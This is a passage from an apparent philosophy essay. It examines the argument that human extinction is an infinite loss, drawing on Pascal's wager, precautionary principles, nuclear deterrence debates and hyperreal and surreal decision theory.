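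The verdict that every option is permissible follows from the standard treatment of ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a game that costs a dollar to play and gives an equal chance of returning nothing or two dollars. The expected gain is zero whether or not one plays, so one may do either. If Hold and Launch are tied, the government may launch. It may also choose an option with a 90% chance of extinction, since that has the same infinite expected loss. I doubt that anyone attracted to premise 1 would accept this result, but the most orthodox rule gives it.

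The remaining possibility is that comparing expected losses doesn't determine which options are permissible. Hájek's version of Pascal's rule applies only "when there is" an act of greatest expected value, which can be read as requiring a single best act. One can also deny that two infinite losses are equal in any sense that matters. If Hold and Launch are truly tied, the government does nothing wrong by tossing a coin. But if the comparison doesn't determine what is permissible, launching may still be very wrong for some other reason, such as its higher probability of extinction, which some philosophers propose to use as a tie-breaker.

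Hájek compares Pascal's wagerer to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Since practical reasoning plainly isn't useless, he concludes that something must be wrong with decision theory, with infinite utilities, or at least with combining them.

Only the verdict that every option is impermissible rests on judging an act by its expected loss alone. Expected-value theory compares the act with its alternatives. In the flood barrier example, an expected loss of 350 euros a year was acceptable because the alternative was 500, while a smaller loss of 320 was unacceptable when the alternative was 200.

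An infinite expected loss counts decisively against an act if some alternative has a finite expected loss. A defender of the argument could rewrite premise 4 to say this, and the result would be quite plausible. The rewritten premise would make Launch impermissible if Safe were available. But every available option carries some background risk of extinction, so the premise never applies.

Jackson and Rogers think Pascal's critics have found a fault in the formal apparatus, not in the basic idea. They imagine two heavens that offer the same endless happiness, one with a probability of 0.000001 and the other with a probability of 0.999999. Clearly one should prefer the second, even though multiplying either probability by an infinite value gives the same result. Likewise, one should prefer Hold to Launch if Launch's one unit of benefit is trivial. That is a good reason to look for a better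 way of comparing infinite losses.

### Counting only the added risk

One repair is to leave the background risk out, since the government did not put the asteroids there and its choice does not affect them. On this view, it should count only the risk an option adds, which is the difference between the option's extinction probability and that of a stated alternative. Launch adds 0.001 − 0.000001, or 0.000999, compared with Hold. Multiplying this by an infinite disvalue gives an infinite loss. Hold adds nothing compared with itself, and zero times infinity is zero by the usual convention. Launch is then impermissible and Hold is not.

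The extra expected loss from choosing Launch over Hold is the expected loss of Launch minus that of Hold. This is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention. Since ∞ + 1 = ∞, the difference would have to be 1, but since ∞ + 5 = ∞, it would also have to be 5. The repair gets an answer by subtracting the probabilities before multiplying by D. The order makes no difference when D is finite, but when D is infinite, subtracting first gives an infinite loss and multiplying first gives an undefined result.

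A defender can justify subtracting first by comparing the options case by case. Hájek and Jackson describe several proposals of this kind, which use the expected difference between two options instead of the difference between their expectations. Suppose there are a million equally likely ways for the future to go. In one, humanity dies out whatever the government does. In 999, it dies out only if the government launches. In the other 999,000, it survives either way. The extinctions cancel in the first case, Launch is infinitely worse in the next 999, and Launch is better by its one unit of benefit in the rest. Overall, Launch is infinitely worse, and this method reaches that result without subtracting one infinite total from another.

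This works only because Launch leads to extinction in every case in which Hold does. If Launch would instead have removed the threat in the one case where Hold leads to extinction, then Hold is infinitely worse in that case, Launch is infinitely worse in many others, and the sum is ∞ − ∞ again. Refraining can also add risk, as in Nye's example of unilateral disarmament, which might embolden aggressors and leave people "both red and dead", in the terms of the Cold War slogan. The same difficulty arises with any act that might prevent extinction.

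The repair also requires choosing an alternative for comparison. "Doing nothing" is an obvious but ambiguous candidate, because in one sense it includes a government's ceasing to maintain its missile warning system, which is a drastic step.

### Nature as the baseline

Taleb and colleagues take the record of nature as their baseline. They defend a strict precautionary principle, on which an action that may cause severe harm to the public should not go ahead without near-certainty that it is safe. They apply it only to "ruin", a total, irreversible loss. Their reasoning about ruin is close to premises 1 to 3, and they count the harm as infinite because it lasts for all future time.

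They do not conclude that people should do nothing. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can spread uncontrollably and affect the whole food system, but they leave vaccination and small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management, because the harm would stay local. They argue that ordinary activity is acceptable because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations every day for three billion years, so risks of that kind are practically zero. They give the same answer to someone who worries that scratching his nose might set off a chain of events that ends all life.

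The record is evidence that scratching one's nose is very safe, but it does not show that the probability of causing extinction is exactly zero. If extinction is an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite. Taleb and colleagues accept this elsewhere in the same paper, where they say that a probability one expects to be zero still produces infinities if there is any uncertainty about it.

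The record also covers life on Earth as a whole, including species that died out, such as the dinosaurs. And any creatures who can look back at the past will find that their own ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was, so the survival of our ancestors is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Even if nature's risk did count as zero, the verdict on an option would depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose that nature's own extinction risk is one in a million per century, that existing nuclear arsenals raise the total to one in a thousand, and that a treaty could cut it to one in two thousand. The treaty removes risk compared with the present, but it leaves an added risk of 499 in a million compared with nature, and that added risk times an infinite disvalue is infinite. A government that took nature as its baseline would have to condemn the treaty as well as the arsenals. If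 it could not get back to nature's level of risk, every option would again be impermissible.

Taleb and colleagues would probably welcome the treaty. They advise people to deal with a threat by removing its cause, and they warn that new interventions tend to bring new dangers. This seems sensible as a rule of thumb, but a government that follows it must be able to judge that halving a risk is better than leaving it unchanged.

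The same problem affects their reply to critics who say that nothing is completely safe and that people take risks whenever they cross the road. They reply that one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else, which is a good reason not to treat road accidents like extinction. They also point out that people look before crossing instead of crossing blindfolded. But looking only reduces the risk, so if the possible loss were infinite, crossing with open eyes would have the same expected loss as crossing blindfolded. Someone who thinks care matters when everything is at stake needs a theory on which a smaller chance of ruin is better than a larger one.

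### Risks that add up over time

Taleb and colleagues have another reason for refusing small risks of ruin, and it does not depend on infinite harm. A one-in-ten-thousand risk may look reasonable as a one-off. But if it is reasonable once, it is reasonable the next time, and the time after that. If someone takes n independent risks, each with probability r, the chance that at least one of them ends in ruin is

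1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a one in ten thousand risk of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 1% after a hundred exposures, 63% after ten thousand and 99.3% after fifty thousand. For any constant risk above zero, the chance approaches 100% as exposures accumulate. So they conclude that one must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, which is close to what Schell concluded from the infinite badness of extinction.

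Nye reports that advocates of nuclear abolition reason in the same way. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on one toss, but a 99.9% chance of landing heads at least once in ten. He adds that a 1% chance of nuclear war every forty years becomes 99% after eight thousand years. That figure is too high if the periods are independent. Eight thousand years contain 200 periods of forty years, and 0.99 to the 200th power is about 0.13, so the chance of war is about 87%. Reaching 99% would take more than eighteen thousand years. The correction makes little difference to the argument, since the chance still ends up close to 1.

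Nye objects that the periods are not independent. He says human affairs are more like loaded dice, where one throw changes the odds on the next. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. The crisis frightened the leaders on both sides, which made war less likely in 1963. The novelist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was a mathematical certainty, but none occurred. Nye accepts that a purely accidental war might fit the coin model, but thinks such wars are rare and might stay limited.

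This is a fair criticism of Snow's certainty, but a lack of independence does not by itself prevent the risk from adding up. Let r₁ be the chance of extinction in the first period, r₂ the chance in the second if humanity survives the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n periods is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

and this is true however much one period influences the next. If the risk never falls below some fixed level, such as one in a thousand, the product shrinks toward zero. Learning from a crisis helps in the long run only if people go on learning, so that the risk keeps falling. It can also rise again. By Nye's own account, many people in the early 1980s thought that war was close, two decades after Cuba.

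Humanity could still survive forever even if the risk never reached zero, as in the earlier example of a risk that halves every century. Nye reports that abolitionists complain that halving the risk every year would never eliminate it. That is true, but extinction is inevitable only if the risk doesn't fall or falls too slowly, and knowing that the risk is positive doesn't tell us whether either is the case.

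Cumulative risk applies to Hold as much as to Launch. If the government faced the same choice every century and the risks never changed, humanity would eventually die out with probability 1 under either policy. The policies would still differ in how long humanity could expect to last. By the formula from Thorstad's model, humanity would last an expected 999 centuries if the government always launched and 999,999 centuries if it always held.

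If each century is worth 1 unit and each launch adds 1 more, always launching has an expected value of about 2,000 units and always holding about a million. A single launch can be worth the risk when the future is worth only 999 units, because the break-even point is about 1,001, but always launching is far worse than always holding. Repetition is therefore a strong reason to take small extinction risks seriously, but this reasoning depends on giving each century a finite value and counting the centuries. If extinction is infinitely bad whenever it comes, the extra 999,000 centuries gained by holding make no difference.

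## Infinite losses on both sides of a choice

In the choice between Hold and Launch, Hold is clearly the cautious option. Its small risk of extinction comes from asteroids and other causes that the government did not create. Many real choices have no such option, because a step meant to prevent extinction could cause it in another way. Critics raised this problem with Pascal's wager long before anyone applied his reasoning to human extinction.

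### Rival gods

Pascal considered two possibilities, that the Christian God exists or that no god does. Duncan reports in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that most people who discuss the wager think the omission of every other god is fatal to it. The Philosophers' Magazine credits an early version of this objection to the French philosopher Diderot.

In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Graham Oppy considers several kinds of god that might exist. Pascal's is a jealous god, who rewards all and only those who wager on him. A very nice god would reward everyone, and a very perverse god would reward everyone except those who wager on it. If each has a positive probability and the reward is infinite, then many wagers have infinite expected value, and so does wagering on no god at all. Unlike in Hájek's proof, where every act had some chance of leading to the same heaven, different acts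 here lead to different heavens.

The problem is worse if some gods might punish people for wagering. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe a god who rewards people for proportioning their beliefs to the evidence and severely punishes those who believe in order to avoid future harm. This god would punish anyone who took Pascal's advice. If heaven is infinitely good and hell infinitely bad, wagering for Pascal's God has both an infinite expected gain, because he might exist, and an infinite expected loss, because the other god might.

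Some defenders of Pascal reply that only traditional religions deserve any credence, and that philosophers made up the perverse gods for the sake of argument. But traditional religions disagree about what a person must do to be saved.

### A precaution that could end in extinction

Elster's *Pascal and decision theory* (2003) begins with a case of the same form. Suppose a plausible model of the atmosphere implies that global warming will end humanity unless people drastically cut their use of fossil fuel. The probability may be small or impossible to estimate, but the possibility seems real. No finite benefit from coal and oil can outweigh the extinction of humankind, so people ought to make the cuts.

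Elster then adds a plausible model of the economy in which the cuts cause a global economic collapse, leading to nuclear war and a nuclear winter that kills everyone. The reasoning that required the cuts now forbids them as well. Elster asks what we should do, and points out that his readers will recognise Pascal's Wager and the many-gods objection.

The philosopher Neil Manson used the objection against the precautionary principle, which Taleb and colleagues defend in a strict form. According to Turner and Hartzell, Manson holds that every version of the principle specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence linking some activity to that harm, and a remedy. In the version he calls the catastrophe principle, the harm is catastrophic and the standard of evidence is as weak as possible, requiring only that, for all anyone knows, the activity might cause the catastrophe.

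Manson objects that a remedy is also an activity. For all anyone knows, banning a technology or shutting down an industry might eventually cause a catastrophe too. The catastrophe principle would then require a remedy for that remedy. Elster's economic model is more detailed than this objection requires, since Manson needs only the possibility that some such story is true.

### Infinity minus infinity

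Suppose, for illustration, that the atmospheric model has a 1% chance of being right, the economic model has a one-in-10,000 chance, and at most one of them is right. The table compares the two options.

| Option | Expected loss from extinctions it would cause | Expected gain from extinctions it would prevent | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep burning fossil fuel | 0.01 × ∞ = ∞ | 0.0001 × ∞ = ∞ | ∞ − ∞ |
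| Make drastic cuts | 0.0001 × ∞ = ∞ | 0.01 × ∞ = ∞ | ∞ − ∞ |

Comparing only the losses gives the same tie that background risk already produced, and counting the gains as well gives no answer, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

If D were finite, one could compare the extra expected loss from burning fuel, 0.01D − 0.0001D = 0.0099D, with the fuel's benefits. That loss would be 9,900 units if D were a million and 9.9 million if D were a billion. The case for making the cuts gets stronger as D grows, but it disappears if D is infinite, because both options then have an infinite expected loss.

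The two infinite losses do not cancel out and leave the ordinary gains and losses to decide, because the difference between them is undefined, not zero. Even finite losses of equal size would cancel only if they were equally probable. Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, argues that the infinite losses do cancel in the case of artificial intelligence, which might destroy humanity but might also turn out to be necessary for its survival. He concludes that the benefits of AI settle the matter in favour of creating it.

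Oppy examines Paul Bartha's proposal for how Pascal's defenders could get rid of the rival gods. Bartha gives salvation a score of 1 and every other outcome a score of 0, so each wager has a finite expected score. A person then multiplies the probability of each god by the expected score of wagering on that god, divides by the average score, and repeats. Bartha accepts only probabilities to which this process returns after a small disturbance. If the candidates are a jealous god and a very nice god, the jealous god ends up with all the probability, since wagering on him brings salvation whichever god exists.

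Applying this to Elster's case gives an odd result, because whichever model starts out more probable becomes almost certain when the step is repeated. Let survival score 1 and extinction 0, and suppose for simplicity that exactly one of the models is right, with a 60% chance that it is the atmospheric one. Making the cuts then has an expected score of 0.6, burning fuel has 0.4, and the average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. The new probability of the atmospheric model is 0.6 × 0.6/0.52, or about 69%. Repeating the step gives 84%, then 96%, and the figure keeps rising toward 100%.

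Pascal wanted people to bring themselves to believe in God because of what was at stake, so a rule that adjusts belief to the stakes at least suits his purpose, although many people object to it even in his case. Scientists who became certain of a climate model because of the stakes would be making a mistake, since the stakes don't change how the atmosphere behaves.

### Deterrence and disarmament

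Few people have feared that cutting emissions would end humanity through nuclear war. But in the debate over nuclear weapons, serious people saw a danger of catastrophe both in keeping the weapons and in giving them up.

Schell, who thought the stake infinite, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, recalls that Schell and the campaigner Helen Caldicott held that deterrence could not last even for the immediate future. Nye credits deterrence with helping to produce the longest period without war between great powers in about four centuries. He compares nuclear weapons to a crystal ball, and suggests that Europe's leaders might not have gone to war in August 1914 if they could have seen the tens of millions of dead and the fallen empires of 1918.

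But deterrence can fail by accident. A nuclear threat deters only if there is some prospect that a state will carry it out, and the greater that prospect, the greater the danger of a war that nobody wanted. Nye calls this problem the usability paradox and sees no way to escape it completely. Making nuclear war less likely can also make conventional war more likely, since an attacker then has less to fear.

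Giving up the weapons would not remove all the danger either. Nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build them, and Nye worried that unilateral disarmament might embolden aggressors. He accepts some risk to future generations because he thinks we owe them roughly equal access to values such as life and liberty, which depends on a high chance of survival.

Nye advises reducing the risk of nuclear war in the near term and reliance on nuclear weapons over time. He says a bomb in the basement is less risky than one on the front line. If extinction is infinitely bad, both options have an infinite expected loss, so the lower risk is no longer a reason to prefer the basement.

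People have also used the infinite stake to argue for opposite policies. In *The sublime rhetoric of Pascal's wager*, Matheson finds the reasoning of Schell's case for abolition in Vice President Dick Cheney's One Percent Doctrine, which held that the United States should respond to a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Cheney argued for using force because of a small chance of catastrophe, while Schell had argued for disarmament on the same grounds. Matheson thinks the result may be an impasse.

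Two philosophers proposed rules for this choice that don't use infinite losses. Gregory Kavka considered a chooser who can rank the possible disasters by likelihood and by severity but has no reliable figures for either. Under his Disaster Avoidance Principle, it is rational for this person to choose whichever option makes it least likely that any disaster will happen. Kavka thought the principle favoured deterrence, although deterrence is more likely to lead to nuclear war, the worse of the two disasters.

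McMahan based his case for unilateral disarmament on a different rule, under which one policy is better than another if it reduces the probability of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the probability of a significantly less bad one. The rule applies only if the rise is not significantly greater than the reduction and the policy has no other bad effects that tip the balance. The invented figures below show how the rules can disagree. They assume that at most one of the disasters happens.

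| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Unilateral disarmament | 1% | 15% | 16% |

On Kavka's rule, deterrence is better, because the total chance of disaster is 15% with deterrence and 16% with disarmament. On McMahan's rule, disarmament is better, because it lowers the chance of war by nine percentage points and raises the chance of domination by ten, which is not significantly more. If disarmament raised the chance of domination by less than it lowered the chance of war, it would lower the total chance of disaster and be better on both rules. The rules conflict only when the increase is slightly larger than the reduction.

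Kavka based his case for deterrence on the claim that nuclear war under deterrence is less likely than Soviet domination under disarmament. The claim is true in the table, where these probabilities are 10% and 15%. It would still be true if the 15% were 12%, but disarmament would then have the smaller total, 13% against 15%. McMahan points out that Kavka also needs to assume that nuclear war under disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan doubts this because he expects a disarmed United States to face very little risk of a large-scale nuclear war. He also notes that supporters of deterrence have insisted that the risk of Soviet domination is not insignificant.

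McMahan also considers the objection that disarmament would make nuclear war more likely because the United States could no longer deter an attack. He replies that the Soviet Union would have no defensive reason to attack a country that did not threaten it. He thinks the real danger would be blackmail, in which the Soviets used or threatened a few nuclear strikes to force a surrender. He doesn't count that as nuclear war, since the destruction would be limited. He adds that blackmail would almost certainly make the Americans try to rebuild their arsenal, and that fear of this would help restrain the Soviets.

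It might, but a race to rebuild nuclear weapons during a crisis could also plausibly start a nuclear war. McMahan can accept this, since he claims only that disarmament would greatly reduce the probability of such a war. Someone who believes that a war has a positive chance of ending humanity, and that this would be infinitely bad, can't accept it so easily, because of swamping.

McMahan claims only that disarmament is better than the existing policy, not that it is the best policy available. A much smaller arsenal, which the United States would keep only to deter nuclear attack, might be better than either.

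### Counting only well-grounded scenarios

Defenders of precaution often reply that only well-grounded scenarios count. Jonas, for example, distinguished well-grounded possibilities of disaster from fearful fantasies. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, similarly complains that philosophers like to invent "what-ifs" about gods with strange motives. People who analyse risks for a living, such as safety engineers at nuclear power plants, can't work this way.

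The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes two versions of the idea. Stephen Gardiner would apply a strict rule of precaution only when, among other conditions, the outcomes are realistic. David Resnik would have people take reasonable measures against serious and plausible threats. He considers a threat plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as an analogy with known cases or a fit with established theory. Resnik adds that a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost certainly won't happen.

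The reply deals well with far-fetched cases. Leben recalls that in 2008 the German chemist Otto Rössler went to court to stop CERN, the European physics laboratory, from switching on its Large Hadron Collider, arguing that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, though none declared it impossible. On the catastrophe principle, that remaining possibility would be reason enough to keep the machine off. Someone who counts only well-grounded scenarios can let the physicists go ahead.

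The infinite argument also works when only one side of a choice has a well-grounded danger. If the atmospheric model in Elster's example held up but the economic model turned out to be baseless, a defender of the argument could ignore the predicted collapse and war and insist on the cuts.

However, the defender needs to say which possibilities are real and which are merely conceivable. Elster considers the lack of an empirical criterion for this distinction a weakness of Pascal's reasoning. Turner and Hartzell describe the difficulty for the precautionary principle as a threshold problem. If the slightest indication of danger is enough, every risky activity counts as a threat. If the standard is strict, the principle applies only when there is a good deal of evidence, but its supporters wanted it for cases in which the evidence is poor.

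An infinite loss makes any probability threshold more awkward, because a scenario just below the threshold is ignored while one just above it outweighs every finite benefit. Suppose a government ignores dangers with a probability below one in 10,000, and a new study moves its estimate for some technology from one in 10,100 to one in 9,900. The risk has hardly changed, but the government must now forbid a technology whose danger it previously ignored. With a finite D of a million units, the expected loss would have risen only from about 99 to about 101.

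No threshold helps when both options could credibly lead to extinction. The dangers of deterrence are well documented. McMahan lists false alarms, which he calls disturbingly frequent, the temptation to strike first, and the spread of weapons to more countries. The dangers of unilateral disarmament are more speculative, but they depend on familiar behaviour, such as a powerful state taking advantage of a weaker one, and many people who studied the subject took them seriously. Once both dangers pass the threshold, the subtraction is again ∞ − ∞.

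Gardiner's rule doesn't apply to such cases. The rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. He would use it only if, among other things, the chosen option guarantees an acceptable minimum. If extinction is the worst outcome of both deterrence and disarmament, the two options tie under maximin and neither guarantees an acceptable minimum. Restricting the rule in this way avoids absurd results, but the government must then choose between deterrence and disarmament on other grounds.

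If extinction is infinitely bad, the better-grounded danger can't be given more weight on the basis of its probability. Weighing dangers by probability is sensible, and it is probably why most people dismiss the economic collapse in Elster's example. If the cuts had a 10% chance of causing a collapse, the collapse a 10% chance of causing nuclear war, and the war a 1% chance of killing everyone, the whole chain would have a probability of one in 10,000, which is why it seems so much less worrying than a 1% danger from the climate. But multiplying either probability by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss.

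### A universe that is already infinite

Nick Bostrom raises a wider problem in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). Cosmologists take seriously the idea that the universe is infinite, and an infinite universe may well contain infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many miserable ones. The total good and the total bad would then both be infinite, and adding or removing a finite amount of either would not change either total. Someone who judges acts by the total value of the world would have to say that no act makes any difference. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis.

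Pascal's rivals are a problem for people who think their choices have infinite stakes. Bostrom's problem also affects people who think their choices have only finite effects, the more modest and more common view. If the world already contains infinite value, a doctor who saves a patient and a murderer who kills someone both leave the total unchanged.

The result also counts against premise 1, because we can't infer from the total value of an infinite universe that extinction is infinitely bad. If extinction would destroy a finite amount of value, the total would be the same without us, so extinction would not be a loss by this measure. If it would destroy an infinite amount, the remaining value would again be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

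One remedy that Bostrom discusses is to judge an act only by the difference it makes, ignoring everything in the universe that it cannot affect. Sandberg and Manheim apply the same restriction when they argue that the value at stake in any decision is finite. This solves the problem for the doctor, whose act makes a finite improvement, but not for the government in Elster's example. If extinction is infinitely bad, the difference between burning fuel and making the cuts is an infinite loss together with an infinite gain.

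## Ranking infinite losses by their probability

Although Hold and Launch have the same infinite expected loss, the government could still choose between them by comparing their probabilities of extinction. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed a similar rule for Pascal's wager in 1994. He held that when several acts all have an infinite expected value, a person should choose the one with the best chance of the prize. Wagering for God is then better than tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, because the coin toss halves the chance of salvation. The corresponding rule for losses is to choose the option with the lowest probability of extinction when every option has an infinite expected loss.

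Hájek finds Schlesinger's rule plausible on its face but points out that Pascal never appealed to it, so anyone who adopts it is giving a different argument. Adding the rule to the extinction argument would also change it, since premises 1 to 4 don't imply that the government should seek the lowest probability. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, adds that the rule looks ad hoc unless it follows from a general account of rational preference.

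Infinite values also cause a problem for the standard defence of expected value, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that if a person's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, each outcome can be given a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. One condition is that if two gambles offer the same two prizes, the person prefers the one with the better chance of the better prize. Another is that if one prize in a gamble is replaced with a better one and the probabilities stay the same, the person prefers the new gamble.

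Both conditions fail if one outcome is worth ∞. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, imagine three coin tosses that all pay an infinite amount on heads. On tails, the first pays nothing, the second pays 10,000 and the third costs 10,000. The second is clearly the best and the third the worst, but all three have an expected value of ∞. Edward McClennen concluded that Pascal cannot both assign an infinite value and rely on the usual reason for maximising expected value. Premises 1 and 2 of the extinction argument face the same problem. A defender therefore needs a theory that keeps infinite losses and explains why probabilities still matter.

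### Numbers that keep infinite losses apart

The hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson introduced, include all the real numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones, and they obey the same rules of arithmetic. If w is a positive infinite hyperreal number, then, unlike with ∞, w/2 is smaller than w, w + 1 is larger, and w − w is zero.

John Conway's surreal numbers allow the same arithmetic. Conway built them in stages, defining each new number by which earlier numbers are below it and which are above it. The first infinite number appears after infinitely many stages, with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on below it and no earlier number above it. Hájek used it to show that the options in Pascal's wager can have different values. Wagering for God only if a die lands on six is worth a sixth as much as wagering outright, and wagering only if a coin lands heads is worth half as much as wagering outright.

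The arithmetic can be done, but we still need an argument that a rational person should follow it. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, gave one for hyperreal numbers by proving a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. He wrote that he did not see how to do the same for surreal numbers. Chen and Rubio did it in 2020, for choices with finitely many possible outcomes.

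Bartha avoids infinite numbers almost entirely by using ratios he calls relative utilities, which compare how much better A is than some worst outcome Z with how much better B is than Z. On this scale, A is infinitely better than B if the person would prefer any chance of A, however small, to having B for certain, even though they would get Z if they didn't get A. This definition uses only preferences between gambles. Bartha proves that the relative utility of a gamble is the average of the relative utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He advises choosing the option with the highest average relative to the best possible outcome.

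He applies this to a harsh version of the wager, in which unbelievers face damnation, and the same method works for extinction. Let extinction be Z, with a score of 0. Survival scores 1 with or without Launch's benefit, since someone who thinks extinction infinitely bad would not run any risk of it to get the benefit. An option's average score is then the probability that humanity survives.

Hájek describes another method, which gives each option two numbers. The first measures the overriding value and the second measures everything else, and the second matters only when options tie on the first. For extinction, the first number can be the negative of the probability of extinction.

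| Method | Hold | Launch | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary infinity | −∞ | −∞ | Neither |
| Hyperreal or surreal w | −0.000001w | −0.001w + 1 | Hold |
| Pairs | (−0.000001, 0) | (−0.001, 1) | Hold |
| Relative utilities | 0.999999 | 0.999 | Hold |

In the second row, Launch falls short of Hold by 0.000999w − 1. Since w is infinite, 0.000999w is larger than any finite number, so Hold would still be better if Launch brought a billion units of benefit. The infinite loss still swamps any finite benefit, as the defender wants, but it no longer swamps the difference between the probabilities.

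One may ask which infinite number extinction should get, since w, 2w and w² are all available. Herzberg replies that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't fix the scale of utilities either, just as physics doesn't decide between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling w doubles both of the expected losses being compared, so their ranking stays the same. But the choice matters if some outcomes are infinitely worse than extinction. For example, if extinction has a disvalue of w and an endless future of torment has a disvalue of w², a one-in-a-trillion chance of that future would outweigh certain extinction.

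Bartha also points out that, on Bartha's definition, calling salvation infinitely valuable just means wanting it at any odds, so its infinite value can't explain that preference. Likewise, someone who calls extinction infinitely bad in this sense has already said that no finite benefit would justify any added risk of it. The theorem shows that this attitude is consistent, but someone who doesn't share it needs another argument for premise 1, such as one that appeals to an endless future.

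### From no risk to the least risk

Premises 1 to 4 imply that every act with a positive probability of extinction is impermissible. Under the least-risk rule, an act is impermissible only if some alternative has a lower probability of extinction. Hold is permissible although it carries a one-in-a-million risk, and Launch would be permissible too if all the alternatives were riskier. Schell's step from the possibility of extinction to its certainty also fails, because 0.01w is less than w.

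This is a large concession, but it gives the defender answers that were unavailable with ordinary infinity. In Elster's example, burning fossil fuel has an expected loss of 0.01w, compared with 0.0001w for drastic cuts, so the government should make the cuts. A treaty that halves the risk of extinction is better than no treaty, and a bomb in the basement is better than one on the front line if it is less likely to end humanity. The defender can also count only the added risk, since subtracting the background risk now gives the same result whether it is done before or after multiplying by w.

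But the verdicts depend on the probabilities, as Chen and Rubio show with an example of three gods. Zeus rewards only his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists and damns everyone else. A person who gives Zeus a probability of 50%, Athena 30% and Apollo 10% should worship Zeus. If the probabilities are instead 10%, 20% and 20%, they should be an atheist. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is mathematically coherent, but that a person can't use it to reach a religious life without weighing the evidence.

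If infinite losses can be ranked by their probability, someone who relies on a small credence in an endless good future no longer has to rule out an endless bad one. Suppose they give the good future a probability of 0.1% and an equally intense bad one 0.05%. Extinction then has an expected loss of 0.0005w. If they swap the two figures, extinction has an infinite expected gain, and by the same reasoning they should choose the option most likely to cause it. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident about which probability is larger.

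Another difficulty is that, in an endless future, extinction is not the only way to lose infinite value. Jackson and Rogers compare an eternity of a fairly happy moment, such as eating a decent meal, with an eternity of one of the best moments of a life. Both are infinitely good, and the second is plainly better. If w is the value of an endless future, a policy that made every century of it 1% worse would lose 0.01w. That is ten times Launch's expected loss from extinction, so the government should prefer Launch to a policy that did this damage but carried no risk of extinction. Schlesinger's rule applies only when the prizes are equal. To get a strict least-risk rule, the defender has to hold that extinction is the only infinite loss. That is easier for someone who thinks extinction is bad beyond compensation than for someone who adds up the value of centuries.

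### Any sacrifice for any reduction

Suppose the government has a further option, Guard, which is safer than Hold by one in a trillion and costs a billion units. Guard's advantage over Hold is

0.000000000001w − 1,000,000,000

which is infinite. So the government must choose Guard, and would have to do so at any finite cost. If D were finite, the reduction would be worth a billion units only if D were at least 10^21.

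If deaths short of extinction have finite disvalue, the least-risk rule also requires the government to let a million people die for the sake of Guard's reduction in extinction risk. Reducing the chance of eight billion deaths by one in a trillion prevents only 0.008 expected deaths, so the rest of the justification comes from the infinite loss. Finite goods would also hardly ever affect a decision, since they count only when two options have exactly the same probability of extinction, which almost never happens.

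Chen and Rubio defend a preference of this kind with the case of Theresa, who is choosing between two gods that offer equally good afterlives. She thinks Odin has a 60% chance of existing and Ra 40%, and no amount of money would persuade her to choose Ra. If her preference is infinite, she would refuse even if the gap between the probabilities were very small. On a finite theory, some sum of money should change her mind, unless all the money in the world is worth almost nothing to her. Chen and Rubio think that a person could have Theresa's psychology and that a decision theory should be able to describe it.

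That answers the charge of incoherence, but Theresa is giving up her own money for her own salvation. A government that chose Guard would impose the cost on people who may not share its view of extinction. Bartha remarks in a note that his definition shows how fanatical such an attachment to salvation might appear, and that Pascal's argument has no force for anyone who lacks it.

A defender can also reply that ruinous sacrifices usually raise the risk of extinction. A country that spent everything on Guard would be poorer, less stable and less able to detect an asteroid or contain a pandemic, which would probably raise the risk by more than one in a trillion. This is a good practical reply, since it means the rule would seldom require ruin. But it still treats wealth, health and peace as important only because they affect the probability of extinction. If a sacrifice really did lower the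 total risk by one in a trillion, the government would still have to make it.

### Differences too small to estimate

Nobody can measure the risk of extinction to one part in a trillion. If natural events that kill everyone came every fifty million years instead of every hundred million, the natural risk per century would be two in a million instead of one in a million. That difference is a million times larger than Guard's benefit.

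Some of this uncertainty does no harm. An error in the estimate for asteroids affects Hold and Guard equally, so the government needs to know only the difference between the two. Crude estimates are enough to compare Hold and Launch, because Launch's risk would have to be overstated almost a thousandfold before the ranking changed. But for most everyday choices, nobody knows which option is safer. Building a railway, for example, might reduce pollution, or it might help an epidemic spread. If D is finite, misjudging a probability by a trillionth usually matters little, but if extinction is infinitely bad, mistakenly choosing the riskier of two options always adds an infinite expected loss.

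Hájek and Jackson include imprecise and undefined probabilities among the problems for Pascal's wager. One way for a defender to deal with them here is to say that probabilities in these theories measure a person's own confidence, so the government should act on its best estimate, however rough. This always produces a ranking if the government has an exact estimate for every option, but the ranking may depend on digits that nobody has any reason to trust.

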